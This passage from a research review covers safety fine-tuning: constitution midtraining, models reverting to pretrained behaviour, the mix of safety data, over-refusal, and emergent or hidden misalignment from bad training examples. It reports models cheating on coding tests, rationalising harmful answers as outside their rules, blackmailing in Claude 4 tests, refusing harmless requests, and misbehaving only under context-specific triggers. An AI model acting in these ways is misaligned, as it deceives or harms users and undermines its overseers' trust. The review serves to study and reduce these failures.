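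Baines and colleagues also tried rewards that fit both motives. They added the changes from charter midtraining to a released Gemma 4 model and trained it on the ambiguous assignments. After ordinary fine-tuning, it followed the charter 40% of the time, compared with 20% for a control. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gap was only 8 points, and both models chose by profit more often than by the charter. When the model could reason first, it often discussed the charter and sometimes quoted phrases from the documents, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Adding up a crew's fees may be easier than applying seven clauses in order. If so, reinforcement learning would favour profit because choosing by profit gives the right answer more reliably, but the study doesn't test this.

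Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested later training that contradicts earlier training. They used documents, demonstrations and reinforcement learning to teach an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters a constitution of five rules. They then rewarded it for breaking one of two rules. One version rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised in a particular way, and the other trained it on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating.

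The constitution delayed the first behaviour, giving harmful answers to disguised requests, but didn't prevent it. Halfway through the training, the model did this for 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a model without the constitution. By the end, the two rates were about equal. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm learned the behaviour just as slowly, so that rule didn't cause the delay. The models also learned to cheat on coding tests, even when the researchers mixed in rewards for following the constitution.

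Some of the values survived in areas that the rewards didn't cover. After training that rewarded cheating in code, the models with the constitution cheated about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks. After training on harmful requests, they lied barely more than before, while the original model lied more. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that Kutasov and colleagues may have seen values persist because their later training didn't reward the opposite behaviour.

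The constitution also remained visible in the models' reasoning after they had stopped obeying it, as happened with the dispatcher. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included a claim that the rules didn't apply, for example because the weapon in question was small. For the original model, the figure was 34%. Giving the reasons behind the rules made little difference, which conflicts with Chloe Li and colleagues' finding that explanations make models less likely to reinterpret their rules.

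*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to use early documents to limit how far a bad lesson spreads. About 56,000 synthetic documents, or 200 million tokens, presented cheating on tasks as compatible with good behaviour. A 70-billion-parameter model that believed this should have been able to learn to cheat without becoming worse in other ways. According to Khursheed and colleagues, the documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment once the model really learned to cheat.

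*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports more success with a special marker. Its researchers fine-tuned models on risky advice written in a harmless style, such as German or Shakespearean English, with the marker attached. In models given suitable midtraining, the style carried over to prompts without the marker, but the bad advice carried over much less. A method that relies on the prompts used during fine-tuning, without midtraining, worked better.

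### How closely the tests match developers' practice

Baines and colleagues based their methods on public descriptions and expect that the leading developers have better ones. Their instruction stage used a tenth of the tokens in Olmo 3's post-training and left out reasoning training and human feedback. They trained most versions only once and used a few model families. The dispatcher's task is also much simpler than the situations that concern safety researchers. They generated the documents from a short specification, whereas Kutasov and colleagues worked hard on document quality and found that it mattered.

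The fine-tuning was artificial as well. In a real set of safety demonstrations, many examples would favour the intended values over the alternatives and so push against the 164 bad ones. The Qwen2.5 result suggests that this may not protect the model much, but Qwen3 did better. But real fine-tuning sets are also so large that a developer could easily overlook a few hundred examples that reward the wrong thing.

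Khursheed and colleagues describe their rewards as deliberately artificial. Every coding task allowed cheating, and half of each batch of requests came in the disguise. OpenAI used only one kind of document, and its researchers suggest that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the documents might work better earlier in training. These results don't rule out a better recipe, but together they count against relying on early documents to correct mistakes in later data.

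### Falling back on pretrained behaviour

A different explanation for fragile safety training is that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this *elasticity*. They treat a model as a program that compresses its training data, with most of its limited capacity going to the largest dataset. If the pretraining data is $k$ times the size of the safety data, then adding a little new data worsens the model's compression of the safety data about $k$ times as fast:

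$$\frac{d\gamma_{\text{safety}}}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_{\text{pretraining}}}{dl}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how badly the model compresses each dataset, $l$ is the amount of new data relative to the safety data, and $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to a constant". Olmo 3 trained on about 130 times as many tokens before post-training as during it, so on this theory the effects of post-training would be far easier to disturb than those of earlier training.

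Ji and colleagues saved copies of models with up to 13 billion parameters at different points during fine-tuning. They then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers, and earlier copies on later copies' answers. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by very little. This may be simply because the earlier answers are easier to predict.

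In their second experiment, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. If this holds generally, a developer can't protect a model just by adding more safety examples of the same kind.

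The theory treats all the data as if the model compressed it at once, so it leaves out the order of training and the learning rate, both of which affect what a model retains. It also can't fully explain the dispatcher results. No model learned the invented charter in pretraining, yet 164 examples moved Gemma 3 27B from profit to the charter about as easily as in the other direction. Direct examples can therefore overcome a model's earlier training even when they don't return it to behavior it learned in pretraining.

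Pretrained habits seem to matter most in situations that later training hardly covers. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4 models blackmailed people in tests because their safety training was mostly chat and included little work with tools. In this unfamiliar setting, the models relied on what they had learned about AI characters from pretraining text. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

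Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can open such gaps. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) showed that a few adversarial examples could undo a model's refusals and that ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened them, "though to a lesser extent". Later work, including Maini and colleagues' test with school mathematics, has confirmed that harmless data can have this effect.

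Some harmless examples do more damage than others. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory of elasticity to individual examples and finds that those with large gradients pull a model back towards its pretrained behaviour most strongly. These are the examples whose answers differ most from what the safety-trained model would have said. A developer could look for them before fine-tuning and leave some out. But the model learns little from examples it already predicts well, so removing examples with large gradients may also remove much of what the developer wanted it to learn.

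## How to compose safety fine-tuning data

Many developers control only the last part of training, where they fine-tune a model on ordinary requests mixed with a smaller number of safety demonstrations. How safe the model is afterward depends on how many demonstrations they include, which harmless requests they mix with them, and how they treat bad examples already in the data. In nearly all the studies below, the safety demonstrations stand in for expert data but were written by language models.

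### How much safety data to include

In an early test, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each mixture. The safety examples paired questions meant to provoke harmful answers with replies from GPT-3.5, most of them refusals. A few hundred examples, about 3% of the mixture, made the model much safer without making it significantly less capable. With too many safety examples, the model began to refuse harmless requests that sounded harmful, such as how to kill weeds, a problem called *over-refusal*.

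*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) cites this work for the rule of thumb that up to 5% safety data is enough and that more can cause over-refusal. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also found in its own tests that each increase in safety data brought a smaller gain in safety and more over-refusal.

But 5% can't be a general limit, because the right share depends on what the model has already learned. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) added a short safety stage to a Portuguese model that had already trained on 291,000 instructions. The study kept 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers fixed and varied the amount of general data. The refusal shares in the table are calculated from these numbers.

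| General data in the safety stage | Refusals in the safety stage | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 100% | 32.4% |
| 40% | 51% | 93.8% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 42% | 87.5% | 5.9% |
| 60% | 34% | 93.8% | 11.8% |

The tests had 16 harmful and 34 harmless requests, and each mixture had one training run. The rise in over-refusal at 60% is only two requests, so it could easily be chance. The fall from 11 refused requests to two is more convincing.

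Refusals made up 42% of the mixture with the least over-refusal, but only about 0.5% of the examples across both stages of fine-tuning. Bianchi and colleagues taught their model to follow instructions and to refuse in a single stage, so their 3% can't be compared with either figure.

General data can also weaken safety training. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) combined 4,000 safety examples with 4,000 to 20,000 general ones. More general data preserved more of the model's abilities but reduced the gain in safety. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), which trained models on pairs of better and worse answers, found that every mixture with general data was less safe than safety data alone, and advises against mixing. But that comparison counts only successful attacks, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

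For a current example, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the Olmo 3 instruction set. Of its 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 (7%) are safety examples from three public collections. The next stage used 270,000 pairs of answers, of which 26,000 (about 10%) concerned safety. Both shares are above 5%, but the examples aren't all refusals, because at least two of the three collections also include harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse.

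### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Such requests may matter more than the overall share. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, built a set of 2,400 examples, half of them ordinary safety data and half harmless requests that sound alarming. They made the second half as follows:

1. A language model rewrote a request to make it sound more dangerous.
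2. A safety classifier checked it. If the classifier didn't object, the language model tried again.
3. The same language model, used as a judge, checked that the request was still harmless, and revised it if it wasn't.
4. Once a request had passed both checks, the language model wrote an answer that helped with the harmless part and avoided or explained the risk.

A professional content reviewer judged 91% of 200 sampled examples suitable. The researchers then took a Llama model that had no safety training and fine-tuned it on this dataset and on several others. The table gives average error rates over several tests.

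| Fine-tuning set | Examples | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety data only | 2,400 | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Alarming but harmless requests only | 2,400 | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Half of each | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Random sample of a larger safety set | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% |
| The whole of that larger set | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |

Replacing half of the safety data with harmless requests cut over-refusal by 29 percentage points, while using eight times as much of the larger safety set changed both error rates by less than three points. The harmless test requests were chosen to provoke refusals from cautious models, so over-refusal would be much lower in ordinary use. The researchers modelled their rewriting process on that of FalseReject, one of the five over-refusal tests, so their set may have had an advantage on that test.

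Refusals generalise broadly when nothing in the data limits them. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training a Qwen model to refuse harmful political requests cut its unsafe answers on other subjects from 26% to 0.1%. But its refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, rose from 2% to 74%.

Adding harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks to safety training data can reduce unnecessary refusals, but it can also make a model easier to attack. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on difficult jailbreak prompts refused 74–84% of new harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks. Adding an equal number of such harmless requests to the training data lowered that rate to 30–51%, but raised the rate of successful attacks on one benchmark from 2–3% to 5–8%.

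The wording of the safety answers also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared answers that only refuse, answers that only give the reasons against a request, and answers that do both. Models trained on reasons alone refused the fewest harmless requests, with either 256 or 2,048 examples. Perhaps this is because reasons, unlike a stock refusal, have to fit the particular request.

### Which safety examples help most

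Adding public safety data to a fine-tuning set can make the model less safe. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 3 model on seven ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation. They added one safety example for every hundred task examples, using two public collections. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| Safety examples added | From BeaverTails | From Aegis |
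|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Random examples | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Refusals only, balanced across types of harm | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| Refusals the model most needed | 13.7% | 4.3% |

About 100 random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled the attack rate, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to noisy examples. Adding more examples raised the rate further. Keeping only the refusals removed most of the increase, so filtering for quality helped more here than the more sophisticated selection method.

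That method, used for the last row, looks for gaps in what the model has learned by comparing its internal activations for its own answer with those for the safe answer. It picks the examples where the safe answer is much more like a refusal than the model's own. A simpler experiment supports the idea. It split harmful prompts into those the model already refused and those it answered unsafely, and paired all of them with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the prompts the model had answered unsafely gave lower attack rates than training on those it had refused, in all three models tested. Demonstrations therefore seem to help most on prompts the model currently gets wrong.

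### How much bad data a mixture tolerates

Fine-tuning data can also contain bad examples unrelated to refusals, such as wrong medical advice. These can cause emergent misalignment, or bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different fractions of bad ones, then asked each model 44 questions designed to reveal harmful intentions. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples gave subtly wrong health advice, whereas with insecure code it appeared at 75%.

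The researchers also monitored a feature inside the model, a direction in its activations that is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. When only 5% of the data was bad, the feature's activity rose substantially but the model still gave no misaligned answers, so the bad examples had an effect that the questions didn't detect.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment with GPT-4o and 6,000 examples, of which between 10% and 90% were correct. Their results also varied by domain:

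| Domain | Quality of answers as correct data increases | Harm to moral alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Improves gradually | None at any mixture tested |
| Finance, health and law | Rises sharply between 10% and 25% correct, then levels off | Noticeable only when more than 75% is bad |

The paper identifies 50% correct data as the turning point for reliable behaviour, but developers shouldn't treat this as a safe limit. Its results section describes the effects of 10% to 25% bad data as insignificant, while its discussion reports a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers at the same proportions. The paper also uses GPT-4o without fine-tuning as its data point for 100% correct data, so the experiment can't distinguish damage caused by bad examples from damage caused by fine-tuning itself. On health advice, the two studies disagree about where misalignment begins, probably because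 they used different graders.

Far fewer bad examples are needed to misalign a model when no good ones are mixed in. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. A random 5% of the set, about 300 examples, misaligned the model at least as much. Wang and colleagues' mixtures with 5% bad data also contained 300 bad examples, but they included 5,700 good ones, and the models trained on them passed the test. The models and subjects differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that good examples can suppress the effect of bad ones.

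Good examples can also repair a model after it has become misaligned. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 updates of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. The paper says in one place that the repair needed 120 examples and in another that it needed 200, but both are far fewer than 6,000. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't fully returned to normal after 180 updates.

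### Why dilution can mislead

These repairs and mixtures look reassuring partly because the test questions don't resemble the bad examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on sets of recipes, 10%, 20% or 30% of which contained fish. Every fish recipe included a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal.

None of the models gave a misaligned answer to the standard questions, but GPT-4o with 20% fish recipes did when the questions were changed to mention the sea. It gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry and 8.7% of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip, though neither question has anything to do with poisoning food.

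Poisonous recipes were 20% of the data but 100% of the recipes with fish. A model can therefore fit the whole set by behaving badly only when fish come up, since none of the normal recipes include fish. As with the planted documents that taught models to respond to a particular phrase, the relevant figure is the percentage of bad examples among those on the same subject.

Dubiński and colleagues found a stronger effect when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 25% when a system prompt asked for the answer inside a Python template. Training on only 20% insecure code lowered that 25% rate only to 22%, and some misalignment remained with 5% insecure code.

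Good examples worked much better after the bad ones than alongside them. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the Python template, only 0.41% of the model's answers were misaligned, though this is still about ten times the rate without the template. The misaligned answers came mainly from two of the eight questions. The two experiments used different amounts of data, but the result fits the general advantage of data that comes last.

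*Inoculation prompting* has the same weakness. This method adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour look requested, so the model is less likely to adopt it generally. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called the model a malicious assistant. The trained model behaved well without a system prompt, but some harmless system prompts, such as one asking it to be direct and honest, brought the misalignment back. The effect was weaker when the model trained on its own answers or on written-out reasoning.

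### Correct bad examples or delete them

A developer who finds bad examples would normally delete them. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) compared deleting bad examples with keeping their prompts and replacing the answers. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and the same number of ordinary conversations. He then deleted or corrected a random part of the bad advice, using a Gemini model instead of a medical expert to write the corrections. Every run had the same number of updates. When he left the data unchanged, 28.5% of the model's coherent answers to 56 unrelated questions were misaligned.

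| Part of the bad advice changed | After deleting it | After correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Each figure is an average of three training runs. The difference at 10% could be due to chance, but the differences at 25% and 50% were statistically significant. Correcting 25% of the bad advice also raised the quality of the model's answers to new medical questions by 13 points out of 100 compared with deleting it.

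The fish recipes suggest why deletion did so little. When Epifano deleted half of the bad advice, nearly all the remaining medical examples were still bad, whereas correcting half reduced the bad share to 50%. If the model learns how to behave in a medical context mostly from medical examples, deletion leaves it with no evidence against the bad advice. This also fits the finding that 300 bad examples can misalign a model as much as 5,900 can, since half of a large set is still far more than enough.

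Epifano's other comparisons partly support this explanation. Rewording 10% of the bad answers without correcting them didn't help. Deleting 25% of them and adding correct answers to the same number of new medical questions gave a rate of 23.1%, between the rates for deletion and correction. Correct medical advice therefore helps on any prompt, and correcting the bad examples may help a little more. Choosing the 25% that a language model rated most harmful, instead of a random 25%, lowered the rate by another 3.5 points.

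Correction also beat deletion by 5 points on a Gemma model and by 15 points on bad financial advice. Epifano tested correction as a later repair too, training the misaligned Qwen models on 1,712 more examples. The misalignment rate fell to 2.4% with corrections, 2.5% with correct answers to other medical questions, and 14.9% with ordinary conversations.

The experiments changed only a small set of added parameters in one layer, on models of 12 to 14 billion parameters. They also never tested deleting all the bad examples, which should work if a developer can find them. Epifano didn't test for misalignment on prompts that resemble the training data, so correction might also leave some misalignment that appears only on such prompts.

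### Practical rules

Experts' time is best spent on cases where the behaviour a developer wants and the behaviour it fears would lead to different answers. In Baines and colleagues' dispatcher task, 2% of the examples determined which motive the model followed, because the rest fitted both. For refusals, an expert might write such cases in pairs, with a refusal for a user who wants to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food and a helpful answer for an owner who asks what dose of an antihistamine is safe for their own dog. The evidence for including both kinds is fairly strong, since several studies found that training on refusals alone causes severe over-refusal. The evidence about motives is weaker because it comes mostly from an invented task.

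Before adding more safety data, developers should look for examples that contradict it. This rule is probably the best supported of these, and the damage from 1% of BeaverTails shows that even a little contradictory data can do harm. If 2% of a set is bad, a random sample of 150 examples has a 95% chance of including at least one bad example. Sampling each source separately is better still, since a small source could be bad throughout. If developers can find only some of the bad examples, correcting them is probably better than deleting them, though the evidence for this comes mainly from one study.

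Every rule that matters needs its own demonstrations. Baines and colleagues' best model followed undemonstrated clauses only about half the time. Similarly, Menezes and colleagues' model refused to help users whose friends were in crisis. Training it on more helpful answers, including answers to such requests, cut over-refusal from 23.5% to 11.8%, a difference of only four test requests. A developer with few demonstrations of a rule can repeat them, within the limits on repetition, but demonstrating the rule in new situations is safer. This advice warrants moderate confidence because the tests used invented rules or very few requests.

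Developers should test the model in contexts that resemble each small part of its training data. If 3% of the set is code from one source, the tests should include questions about ethics and safety in that code's format, with similar system prompts. Dubiński and colleagues found hidden misalignment in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which is good reason to believe that standard tests can miss it. How often it occurs with real fine-tuning sets is unknown.

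A reasonable starting point is for safety data to make up a few per cent of all fine-tuning examples, with about as many harmless requests that sound harmful. This evidence doesn't establish a single best share, so the developer can then try several and measure unsafe answers and over-refusal separately, on a few hundred requests each. Menezes and colleagues tested their final model on 184 harmless requests and could only place its over-refusal rate between 6% and 14%.
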